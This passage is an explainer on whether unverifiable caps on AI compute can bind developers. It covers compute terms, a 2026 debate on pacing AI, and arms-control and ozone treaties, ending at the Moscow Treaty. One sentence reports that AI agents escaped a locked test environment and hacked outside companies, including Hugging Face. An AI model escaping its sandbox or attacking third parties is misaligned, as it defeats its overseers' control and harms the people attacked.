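# Aggregate ceilings without sublimits: can unverifiable compute caps bind AI developers?

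## What is an aggregate ceiling, and what would one limit in AI?

An aggregate ceiling is one limit on the sum of everything that a rule covers. The best-known examples come from arms control, where two states agree on a maximum number of nuclear warheads that covers those on land-based missiles, on submarines and at bomber bases together. In artificial intelligence (AI), the ceiling would limit total compute, the arithmetic that chips perform when a company builds or runs a model. People who want to limit AI are drawn to compute because it comes from physical objects that somebody has to buy, house and power. But a chip looks the same from outside whatever it is calculating, so a government could easily write a compute ceiling and have no means of knowing whether anyone kept to it.

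### The terms, in luggage

An aggregate ceiling is a limit on a total, such as an airline's rule that each passenger may bring 30 kg of luggage in any number of bags. If the airline adds that at most 5 kg of the 30 may be sports equipment, it has set a sublimit, which is a smaller cap on one category within the total. Within these limits, passengers can pack what they like, such as 30 kg of books, or 10 kg of books and 20 kg of shoes. Arms controllers call this freedom to mix, meaning that each party decides what makes up its total.

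The airline also needs a counting rule, which is an agreement on what counts towards the limit and how much each item counts. For example, the rule determines whether a coat over the passenger's arm counts, and whether a pushchair counts in full or at half its weight. Finally, the airline needs verification, a way to check that people keep to the limit. At an airport, this is the scale at the check-in desk.

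An airline can have these in any combination. If it has a scale but no counting rule, passengers will argue about whether a coat counts toward the limit. If it has a careful counting rule but no scale, it has to take the passenger's word for the weight. The 2002 Moscow Treaty between the United States and Russia was about as bare as a ceiling can be. It limited the total number of strategic warheads, with no sublimits, no agreed counting rules and no verification of its own.

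Airlines often have another rule, that no single bag may weigh more than 23 kg. The rule doesn't limit the number of bags, so a passenger with ten 22 kg bags complies with it. Some proposals for AI likewise limit each item but not the total.

### Training, inference and FLOP

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection, and each wrong guess leads to a small correction of the parameters. Post-training is further training that turns the result into a usable product. Engineers show the model examples of good answers, or they let it attempt tasks and reinforce whatever worked (reinforcement learning). Inference is running the model without changing its parameters, for instance to answer a customer's question.

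Training and inference are harder to separate than these definitions suggest. In reinforcement learning, a model must generate many attempts before the good ones can be rewarded, and generating them is inference. The same chips can also do all of this work, for example pre-training a model in March and answering customers' questions in April.

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points. FLOP is a quantity and FLOP per second is a speed, just as litres differ from litres per minute. The quantities are so large that people write them in powers of ten, so 1e24 FLOP means a 1 followed by 24 zeros. Training compute is the FLOP used to produce a model, and the counting rule determines which steps are included, such as failed attempts or reinforcement learning.

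Chips differ in speed, so a count of chips needs a common unit as well. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. The H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second in FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 binary digits. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. No chip sustains its top speed for long, because it spends part of its time waiting for data. A chip's utilisation is the share of its theoretical maximum speed that it delivers.

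### Chips held, FLOP used, single runs

A limit on "compute" can apply to any of three quantities: the stock of chips a party holds on a given day, the flow of FLOP it uses over a period such as a year, or the FLOP used in a single training run.

Take a developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is the stock. At full speed they perform 9.9e19 operations a second. At 40% utilisation that falls to about 4e19, and a year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the flow is

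100,000 × 9.9e14 × 0.40 × 3.15e7 ≈ 1.25e27 FLOP a year.

The developer can use this compute for one very large run or many small ones. In the table, each run uses all the chips.

| Size of each run (FLOP) | Runs in a year | Time per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25e27 | 1 | one year |
| 1e26 | 12 (and half of another) | 29 days |
| 1e25 | 125 | 70 hours |
| 1e24 | 1,250 | 7 hours |

Every row has the same stock and nearly the same flow. A ceiling of 1.25e27 FLOP a year permits all of them, which is freedom to mix applied to compute. The largest run in the first row is 1,250 times the size of the runs in the last, so the ceiling does little to limit the most capable single model, beyond ruling out a run larger than the whole total.

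The stock of chips also doesn't determine the flow of compute over a year. If utilisation drops from 40% to 30%, the year's total falls to about 9.4e26 even though the number of chips stays the same. A developer with 200,000 chips can stay under a ceiling of 1.25e27 by leaving them idle for half the year.

Drafters can therefore choose among several quite different limits:

- A capacity cap limits the chips that a party may hold or connect, whatever it uses them for. The developer above could sit exactly at a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents and do nothing but training.
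- A per-run cap limits the FLOP of any single training run, with no limit on the number of runs. This is the 23 kg bag. At a cap of 1e26 the developer can do twelve full-sized runs a year, and with ten times the chips it can do 125.
- A share cap limits the fraction of a developer's compute that may go to a stated use, such as AI research. At 10% it allows 1.25e26 FLOP here, and twice that once the developer doubles its chips.
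- An aggregate ceiling on flow limits the year's total.

The last of these still needs a decision about scope. A ceiling on all compute would limit answering customers' questions (inference) as well as training, and companies would oppose it for that reason alone. A ceiling on training compute would leave inference unrestricted, but someone would have to distinguish the two on the same chips.

### Two senses of "binding"

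A limit is binding in law when it creates a legal obligation, whether or not anyone can check compliance. The airline's 30 kg limit, for example, still applies under the conditions of the ticket when the scale is broken. A limit is binding in behaviour when it causes a party to do less than it otherwise would.

A passenger who planned to bring only 12 kg is legally bound by the baggage limit, but it doesn't change what she carries. A passenger who owns 40 kg of things and leaves 10 kg at home because she keeps her word has changed her behaviour, even if nobody weighs her bags. The same is true of compute. A developer that plans to use 8e26 FLOP next year is legally bound by a ceiling of 1.25e27, but doesn't have to change its plans. If it had planned to use 3e27 and uses 1.5e27 because of the ceiling, it has broken the law, but the ceiling has still halved its compute.

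Whether a ceiling changes a party's behaviour is hard to observe. A total below the ceiling shows that the party complied, but showing that the ceiling restrained it also requires knowing what the party would have done otherwise. The best evidence of that is usually in the party's own plans.

### The debate of 2026

These distinctions matter to more than lawyers because people inside the AI companies have started asking for a way to slow down. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported over 1,200 signatories, including senior executives; IFP, a Washington think tank, later put the number above 1,300. They wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary, but they did not ask for the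 slowdown itself. These tools are largely what amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, calls "AI verification technologies", technical means by which the United States and China could each slow down without having to trust the other's claims.

A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by continuing, no matter what the others do, although all would prefer that everyone stopped.

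On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited the Hugging Face attack and early signs of recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-level access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training.

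Limiting the rate of AI progress is different from capping FLOP, and Amodei seems to doubt that a FLOP cap would be enough. He sets out four levels of possible coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause, as Aditya Sinha recounts in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. His model for a "speed limit" on self-improvement is SALT, the US-Soviet arms talks that began in 1969, but he concedes that limits on inputs, which include compute, may be "gameable". Amodei also concedes that a verifiable US-China limit may not be achievable, according to Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*.

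Sinha thinks the analogy with SALT fails altogether. The parties to SALT could count missiles by satellite, but nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement, and a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. The objection is strong against a limit on the rate of improvement. It only partly applies to a compute ceiling, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use, even though they can't see what the chips are computing.

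Verification may also be a smaller obstacle than getting both sides to want a deal. Sinha draws on a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two parties. In one of its cases, "Trust", both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. In another, "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to take advantage. Verification would help a lot in the first case but little in the second, where the laggard never wanted to stop. Sinha reads Amodei as assuming the second case and asking for tighter chip controls to keep the laggard from exploiting a pause. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never sign a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one.

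Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the essay within days. Sinha points out that none of the endorsements named a rate, so the endorsers gave up nothing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that the industry should not set its own speed, least of all on the advice of the company currently winning.

President Donald Trump rejected the idea that same weekend, saying America must stay ahead of China, and on the Monday he called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson also objected to the essay, complaining of "fearmongering", according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In the same article, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States wants it from China while restricting China's access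 to compute. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst on Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, says that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept the premise that its own progress is the problem. American voters are less hostile to slowing down than Trump is. In an early October AP-NORC poll cited in josefely's *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), 64% said that AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

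In November, Amodei (2026) turned to domestic law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining legislation whose five principles included "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He repeated that a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable". His evaluators had started work by then, and the White House accord that AI companies signed in September had advocated similar steps. But the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are not giving the evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. If that is right, it is a bad sign for verification across borders, because these companies invited their inspectors in.

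After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions of the announcement. The American version uses "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for the technology, while the Chinese version uses "AI", so the two governments have not yet agreed on a term for the technology or on a counting rule.

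Before the November round, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would try to avoid misreading each other and would exchange good methods for testing the most capable models. He also wanted people to stay in charge of decisions, and a direct line between the governments for serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, though no written statement from the talks includes this (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations", but opposed any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He also said he was against "any form of globalist regulation".

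As of December 2026, officials have reported no limit on compute from the Shenzhen summit. Washington does unilaterally restrict China's access to compute. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department again tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

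## How have treaties written total ceilings, and why did some add sublimits?

No government has signed a ceiling on compute, but governments have capped weapons totals since 1922, beginning with battleships. Negotiators have repeatedly had to choose between a single total and one with sublimits. Countries agree to a single total fairly easily because each can fill it with the weapons it already has. But a country can also fill it with the weapon its rivals fear most, so the rivals ask for a sublimit on that weapon.

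### Washington, 1922: a total for battleships and none for cruisers

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan all had large fleets and plans for larger ones, but Britain and Japan could not afford a naval arms race. In February 1922 all three signed a naval treaty in Washington with France and Italy. It dealt mainly with capital ships, meaning warships, excluding aircraft carriers, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns with a calibre above 8 inches.

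The main clause of the Washington Naval Treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limits each navy's "total capital ship replacement tonnage". The United States and the British Empire got 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Another article limited each ship to 35,000 tons. At that size, the totals come to fifteen ships each for the Americans and the British, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy. Aircraft carriers had a separate total, 135,000 tons for each of the two largest navies, and no navy had a right to move tonnage between carriers and capital ships.

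A total in tons needs a counting rule, since a ship weighs much more with full fuel tanks than with empty ones. The drafters chose "standard displacement", the weight of the ship with its crew, guns, ammunition and food aboard but without fuel or spare water for the boilers. This suited navies that had to cross oceans, because the oil for the journey didn't count. The rule covered only new ships. Older ships kept whatever rating their own navy had given them, and the treaty listed by name the ones each country could keep: eighteen American, twenty-two British and ten Japanese, with a few swaps to follow.

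Cruisers were smaller, faster warships that scouted for the battle fleet, escorted merchant ships or hunted the enemy's. The treaty limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it didn't limit how many a navy could have. A per-run cap on compute likewise limits each run but not the number of runs.

Fanning (1994), in *Peace and Disarmament*, traces the omission to a dispute over submarines. France insisted on 90,000 tons of them, and Britain then refused to limit the cruisers and destroyers it would need to fight them. An American guarantee of French security might have broken the deadlock, but the United States wouldn't give one. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, settled for a limit on each ship. He still claimed that the treaty "ends, absolutely ends, the race in competition of naval armaments".

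Before the treaty, cruisers normally displaced 6,000 to 7,500 tons, and British and American ones usually carried 6-inch guns. Afterwards the British, American and Japanese navies all wanted cruisers of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, a type that became known as the treaty cruiser. Fanning writes that in 1923 Japan began building four and the British naval staff recommended seventeen. The US Navy's board of senior officers asked for sixteen, and at the end of 1924 Congress authorised eight but at first provided no money to build them.

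Navies with small battleship totals had the most to gain from the unlimited classes. Pen and Sword's *Warships After London* says France and Japan took particular advantage of these classes to make up for their inferiority in capital ships. In 1925 a British journalist accused Japan of forcing the other signatories into a naval race. Japan's navy department called the claim sensational but confirmed that it was building 21 cruisers and destroyers and 14 submarines, about 106,000 tons in all, according to the Nelson Evening Mail's *British Cruiser Programme* (1925).

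The treaty caused only part of this. An American admiral had proposed ten 10,000-ton cruisers in 1920, before the conference met, and Japan's building plan of the same year already included twelve cruisers. But the treaty largely stopped battleship building for ten years, which freed shipyards and money, and it made every admiral feel he had to have the largest cruiser allowed. As Fanning explains, the American board wanted 35 knots, a range of 10,000 miles and 8-inch guns within 10,000 tons, which left little weight for armour. In 1926 a senior British official complained that his navy's new cruisers had too much gun and too little protection.

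### London, 1930: a total for each category

The obvious fix was to limit total cruiser tonnage as well, but the navies disagreed about whether to have one total or several. At the 1927 Geneva conference, Britain wanted about seventy cruisers to guard its trade routes, most of them small, and a tight limit on big ones. The US Navy had few bases in the Pacific and wanted big ships that could cross it, so the Americans asked for a total cruiser tonnage to divide as they liked. The conference failed. In talks at the League of Nations, France wanted each navy to have one global tonnage that it could divide among all types of ship. Britain objected because France could have put much of its tonnage into submarines.

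The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, which the same five powers signed in London in April 1930, mostly followed the British view. The United States, Britain and Japan accepted a separate limit for each category:

| Limit in tons | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
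| Light cruisers (guns of 6.1 inches or less) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

The treaty also limited the number of heavy cruisers, to eighteen American, fifteen British and twelve Japanese. It set sublimits within categories too, so destroyers of more than 1,500 tons could make up at most 16% of a navy's destroyer tonnage. France and Italy stayed out of this part of the treaty. If a country outside it built ships that alarmed the United States, Britain or Japan, that party could raise its own limits after giving notice, and the other two could then raise theirs in proportion.

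The negotiators let navies transfer tonnage only between light cruisers and destroyers, which caused little concern, and only up to 10% of the receiving category's limit. The United States could therefore add 15,000 tons of destroyers by giving up 15,000 tons of light cruisers. No navy could transfer tonnage into submarines or from light cruisers to heavy ones.

The treaty also let the United States build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each of its last three heavy cruisers. A heavy cruiser weighed about 10,000 tons, so the negotiators were valuing one ton of heavy cruiser at about one and a half tons of light. Agreeing on this exchange rate let two navies that wanted different ships call themselves equal. The totals explain the odd figure of 15,166. Britain's two cruiser limits came to 339,000 tons and the American ones to only 323,500, but if the United States used the option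 three times, it would have 150,000 tons of heavy cruisers and 188,998 tons of light ones, two tons short of the British total.

The limit on heavy cruisers seems to have changed what navies planned to build. On 30 April 1930 the First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister for the British navy, told the House of Commons that Britain would not build three heavy cruisers from its 1928 and 1929 programmes. According to Hansard (1930), the United States had come to the conference planning 23. The treaty allowed it 18, of which only 15 could be complete before 1936. Congress might never have paid for all 23, so the American reduction is uncertain. The British reduction is clearer because the three ships were already in the navy's annual programmes.

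The new line between heavy and light cruisers depended on gun size, so a light cruiser could still be as large as a heavy one. All three navies took advantage of this and built light cruisers of roughly 10,000 tons, with twelve or fifteen guns of about 6 inches. After the treaty lapsed, Japan replaced the guns on its Mogami class with 8-inch ones, which made the ships heavy cruisers.

The treaty let navies replace old ships within each category. In May and June 1930 the American government asked Japan and then Britain to confirm in writing that "category" here also meant "sub-category". Both agreed, so no navy could replace an old light cruiser with a heavy one.

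### SALT II: equal totals for unlike forces

Nuclear negotiators met the same problem in the 1970s. Strategic nuclear forces consist of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) on land, submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) and heavy bombers. The Soviet Union relied most on its ICBMs, while the United States had far more bombers. A launcher is the silo or submarine tube that holds a missile. When Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979, the two sides declared these numbers:

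| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| SLBM launchers | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Total | 2,283 | 2,504 |

The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II) limited each party's combined total of launchers and bombers to "an aggregate number not to exceed 2,400", and to 2,250 from January 1981. Within that total, each party had "the right to determine the composition of these aggregates". This avoided an equal limit on each type of weapon, which would have meant cutting American bombers to the Soviet level or letting the Soviet Union build hundreds of bombers it didn't have. To reach the lower total, the Soviet Union would have had to remove 254 launchers or bombers and the United States 33, but each could largely choose which.

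This total counted each launcher once, whether its missile carried one warhead or ten. That mattered because engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target, a design known as MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles).

MIRVs were most alarming on ICBMs, which were becoming accurate enough to destroy other missiles in their silos. If an attacker aims two warheads at each silo, one missile with ten warheads can destroy five enemy missiles. If those also carry ten each, the attacker has used ten warheads to eliminate fifty. In a crisis, this gives both sides a reason to fire first.

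SALT II therefore put sublimits inside the total, each nested in the one before:

- at most 1,320 launchers of MIRVed missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles, taken together;
- within the 1,320, at most 1,200 launchers of MIRVed missiles;
- within the 1,200, at most 820 launchers of MIRVed ICBMs.

2,250 ICBMs with ten warheads each would carry 22,500 warheads. The last sublimit reduces that to 8,200. A party that wanted more MIRVs had to put them on submarines, where the missiles were less accurate at the time but much harder for an enemy to find, so neither side would have to fire them early for fear of losing them.

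The counting rule had to work without inspectors, because the treaty relied on each side's own satellites and other "national technical means" for verification. Satellite images can show a silo but not the number of warheads inside a missile. The drafters counted a launcher as MIRVed if it belonged to a type that had launched MIRVed missiles in tests, whatever it actually held. This rule could overcount MIRVed launchers, but it could be applied without opening any missiles.

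The US Senate never approved SALT II, but both governments said they would observe its limits. The United States first exceeded one in November 1986, when it equipped one more B-52 bomber with cruise missiles and went over the sublimit of 1,320. Its overall total was still within the ceiling.

### START I: sublimits and discounts

START I, which George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in July 1991, added a limit on total warheads. Each side could have up to 6,000 warheads on no more than 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers. At most 4,900 of those warheads could be on ballistic missiles, including at most 1,540 on heavy ICBMs and 1,100 on mobile ICBMs.

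The sublimit on heavy ICBMs affected only the Soviet Union, which had 308 of these very large missiles, while the United States had none. Each missile carried ten warheads, and the sublimit was exactly half of the 3,080 total. Mobile ICBMs travelled on trucks or trains, which made them hard to find and therefore to count, and the Americans had at one point wanted to ban them. The limit of 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles left 1,100 that a party could use only on bombers. Bombers take hours to arrive and can turn back, which makes them poor weapons for a surprise attack.

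The counting rules were much longer than SALT II's. Every missile of a given type counted as carrying the same agreed number of warheads. For a new type, this was normally the largest number of warheads in any flight test. But a party could test a big missile with one warhead and add more later, so the drafters included a minimum. It was 40% of the weight the missile could carry, divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it, rounded down. For example, a missile that could carry 4,100 kg and had a lightest warhead of 200 kg counted as at least eight warheads (0.4 × 4,100 / 200 = 8.2), even if its owner had only tested it with one.

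The rules deliberately undercounted the warheads on bombers. Each of the first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although it could carry up to twenty. Each of the first 180 Soviet ones counted as eight. A bomber that carried only other nuclear weapons, such as bombs, counted as one. An American force of 150 cruise-missile bombers could therefore carry 3,000 warheads but use up only 1,500 of the 6,000 allowed. Drafters can thus favour one type of weapon over another through the counting rule alone. Here the undercounting favoured bombers, as the sublimit on ballistic missiles also did, because a party could have more warheads if it moved them from missiles to bombers.

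### New START: three totals and no sublimits

Later negotiators dropped these sublimits. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had a total and almost nothing else. New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010 and which expired in February 2026, had three totals:

- 700 deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers;
- 1,550 warheads counted for them;
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not.

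The difference between 700 and 800 left room for submarines under repair and empty silos. It also stopped either side from keeping a large reserve of empty launchers to fill in a crisis. Otherwise each party had "the right to determine for itself the composition and structure" of its forces. This suited both parties, because Russia was replacing old missiles in silos with new mobile ones, which START I's sublimits had restricted, and the United States kept a large share of its warheads on submarines.

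New START let each country choose its mix of weapons, but it set detailed rules for counting them in a separate article. START I had assigned each missile an agreed number of warheads. New START instead counted the warheads actually on each missile, so if a country removed two of a missile's three warheads, the missile counted as one warhead. This was fairer to a country that removed warheads, but harder to check than START I's cruder method. Satellites couldn't confirm the count, so the treaty needed inspectors who could go to a base, choose a missile and count its warheads.

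Bombers were an exception, because each counted as one warhead however many it could carry. Neither side normally kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so under the rule for missiles, inspectors would have counted zero weapons on them. Counting what each bomber could carry would have included weapons that were in storage. The negotiators compromised on one warhead per bomber, which brought bombers under the warhead limit but used up little of it.

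Each bomber counted as only one warhead toward the limit of 1,550. Suppose a country has 60 bombers that can each carry twenty cruise missiles. They count as 60 warheads and leave room for 1,490 warheads on other missiles. With every bomber loaded, the country has 1,490 + 1,200 = 2,690 warheads and is still exactly at the limit, so 1,550 is not the number of warheads each side could use. The two governments accepted this for the same reason that START I had discounted bombers, which worried them less because they are slow and can turn back.

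### The Montreal Protocol: weights as a counting rule

Environmental negotiators have made more use of weights than arms controllers. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits gases that damage the ozone layer. Some of these gases do far more damage per tonne than others, so a country could meet a limit in plain tonnes by cutting the weak ones and keeping the strong ones. The protocol therefore has each country multiply its tonnes of each gas by a weight, the gas's ozone-depleting potential, and add up the results. The limits apply to these sums for both production and consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports.

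Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) shared one total. CFC-12, a refrigerant, has a weight of 1.0, and CFC-113, a solvent used to clean electronics, has a weight of 0.8. A country with a large electronics industry could keep more of its solvent by cutting refrigerants faster. Halons, the gases in some fire extinguishers, had weights of 3 to 10 and a separate total. If they had shared the CFC total, a country could have kept ten tonnes of CFC-12 by giving up one tonne of the strongest halon.

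In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to limit hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) as well. HFCs replaced many CFCs and are harmless to the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. Each HFC is weighted by how much a tonne of it warms the climate over 100 years, compared with a tonne of carbon dioxide. HFC-134a, common in car air conditioners, has a weight of 1,430, and HFC-32, common in room air conditioners, has a weight of 675.

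A country whose limit is the equivalent of 143,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year can use 100 tonnes of HFC-134a, because 100 × 1,430 = 143,000. It could instead use about 212 tonnes of HFC-32 (143,000 / 675 ≈ 212), or 50 tonnes of HFC-134a and about 106 tonnes of HFC-32.

But there is no scientific reason the period must be 100 years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose 2007 report contains these weights, also published weights for 20 years. HFC-32 stays in the atmosphere for about five years and HFC-134a for about fourteen, so HFC-32 does more of its damage early and looks worse over a short period. In the table, each limit is just enough for 100 tonnes of HFC-134a.

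| Period | Weight of HFC-134a | Weight of HFC-32 | Limit (tonnes of CO2 equivalent) | HFC-32 allowed instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1,430 | 675 | 143,000 | 212 tonnes |
| 20 years | 3,830 | 2,330 | 383,000 | 164 tonnes |

The gases are the same in both rows. A country that switches entirely to HFC-32 gets 48 tonnes more under the 100-year weights only because the negotiators chose to add up the warming over a longer period. Someone who wanted to help makers of HFC-32 could argue for the longer period without mentioning the limit.

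The same problem comes up with chips. Counting in H100-equivalents weights each chip by its speed in one number format, FP16. The same chips could add up to a different total if they were weighted by their speed in another format.

The Montreal Protocol's parties can adjust the ozone weights in response to new evidence without writing a new treaty. If they can't reach consensus, a qualified majority can decide, and the change then applies to every party, including any that voted against it. The naval treaties had no such procedure, so their signatories had to call another conference to close the cruiser gap, and eight years passed between Washington and London. Eight years would be a very long time for a compute ceiling, since chips and training methods change much faster than cruisers did.

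### Telling the categories apart

Sublimits work only if people can tell the categories apart. The London negotiators could sort ships by gun size, and the SALT II negotiators could sort missiles by their flight-test records. Even so, navies built ships that barely qualified for their category.

The most useful sublimits on compute would separate training from inference, but an inspector can't tell the two apart by counting chips. A compute treaty might therefore have to set a total without sublimits, because nobody could check them. New START also set a total without sublimits, but it could do so partly because inspectors could count the warheads on a missile.

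## What happened under the Moscow Treaty, a ceiling without counting rules?

The United States and Russia signed the Moscow Treaty (officially the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, or SORT) in May 2002. It set only an overall limit of 2,200 strategic nuclear warheads for each country. Both countries cut their arsenals deeply over the following years, but the United States had announced its cut six months before the signing, so the treaty may not have caused much of the reduction.

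### Russia wanted START, the United States a handshake

When George W. Bush became president in 2001, each country had close to 6,000 warheads under START I's counting rules. Bush asked the Pentagon for the lowest number that would keep the United States safe, and after several months it gave a range of 1,700 to 2,200. On 13 November 2001, at a press conference with Vladimir Putin, Bush announced that the United States would cut its warheads to that range over the next decade. He offered to write it down but thought a handshake would do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*, a briefing for members of Congress. Secretary of State Colin Powell later told senators that the two sides never negotiated the number. Bush's message to Putin was "Come with us or not," as Powell put it in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty on Strategic Offensive Reduction*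 (2002).

Putin wanted a lower limit of 1,500 warheads and a formal treaty. In January 2002 his negotiators asked for something like START with a smaller total, including its counting rules, inspections and procedures for destroying weapons. They also wanted a statement that American missile defences would not threaten Russia's deterrent.

By some reports, Russia wanted to count every missile and bomber as carrying the most warheads it could hold. Under that rule, a party could lower its total only by destroying missiles, submarines or bombers. The Russians cared about this because the Pentagon planned to store many of the warheads it removed, and could later put them back if the missiles still existed.

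Pentagon officials didn't want a binding limit. Douglas Feith, an undersecretary of defense, told senators it would be imprudent to set the level and type of American nuclear forces "in stone". Powell favoured a binding agreement because it would help Putin with critics at home who thought he had given Washington too much. In March, Joseph Biden and Jesse Helms, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, insisted that any agreement come to the Senate as a treaty. Bush agreed and announced a treaty on 13 May.

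Russia got its treaty but lost nearly every argument about the contents. By early May it had apparently accepted that the treaty would not use START's counting rules or require either side to destroy anything. The United States didn't get the counting rule it wanted either. Powell told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that American negotiators had proposed a detailed definition of the warheads to be counted but had failed to get it.

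The United States and Russia also couldn't agree on a title. The English title includes "Strategic Offensive Reductions" but doesn't name what the parties will reduce. The Americans reportedly avoided the word "arms" because it might imply that they had to destroy weapons. Russian grammar required a noun for what was being reduced, so the Russian title refers to "potentials".

### A treaty of fewer than 500 words

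The treaty's only limit is in Article I, which requires each party to reduce its "strategic nuclear warheads" so that by 31 December 2012 their number "does not exceed 1700-2200". The limit is written as a range because Bush had announced a range. In practice, the ceiling was 2,200 and there was no minimum.

The drafters didn't define "strategic nuclear warheads". They referred to three public statements by the two presidents that describe different things. Bush had promised to cut "operationally deployed strategic nuclear warheads". On the same day Putin had proposed at least a threefold cut in "strategic offensive arms", a term that traditionally means missiles, launchers and bombers. A month later he spoke of 1,500 to 2,200 nuclear warheads for each side, without saying which ones.

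Article I also lets each party "determine for itself the composition and structure" of its forces, with no sublimit on any type of weapon. The 1993 START II treaty would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, but it never took effect. Under the Moscow Treaty, Russia could keep as many of these missiles as fit within the total.

The other articles were mostly procedural. START I remained in force, a Bilateral Implementation Commission was to meet at least twice a year, and either party could withdraw on three months' notice without giving a reason. Earlier treaties had required six months' notice and a claim that extraordinary events had jeopardised the country's supreme interests.

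The treaty was to expire on 31 December 2012, the day its limit took effect, so the ceiling would have applied for one day. Until then, according to the Bush administration's commentary in the Arms Control Association's *Letter of Transmittal and Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty* (2002), each party could keep as many warheads as it liked, provided it stayed within START I.

During the talks, the Americans asked for a withdrawal period of only 45 days and for a right to exceed the limit temporarily if world events required it. The Congressional Research Service explains that they ended up needing neither. The treaty set no interim limits, so a party could exceed 2,200 on any day before the treaty's last day without breaking it.

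### How nearly 4,000 warheads could count as 2,200

The Moscow Treaty had no counting rule, so the United States used its own. It counted warheads on missiles in land-based launchers or aboard submarines, and nuclear weapons loaded on bombers or stored at bomber bases, except for a few spares. It didn't count warheads stored elsewhere, or the empty places on missiles and submarines that could hold them.

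The Congressional Research Service compared this with what the planned American force could carry. The Navy was converting four Trident submarines to non-nuclear weapons but keeping their launch tubes, and it expected to have two more submarines in overhaul at any time. The Air Force assigned many bombers to non-nuclear units from day to day. If everything these submarines and bombers could carry had counted, the United States would have had nearly 4,000 warheads.

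The briefing doesn't itemise the difference, but its other figures allow a rough reconstruction. Each Trident submarine had 24 missiles. The table uses eight warheads per missile for the converted submarines and five, the number the Pentagon had planned under START II, for those in overhaul.

| Left out of the American count | Warheads it could carry |
|---|---|
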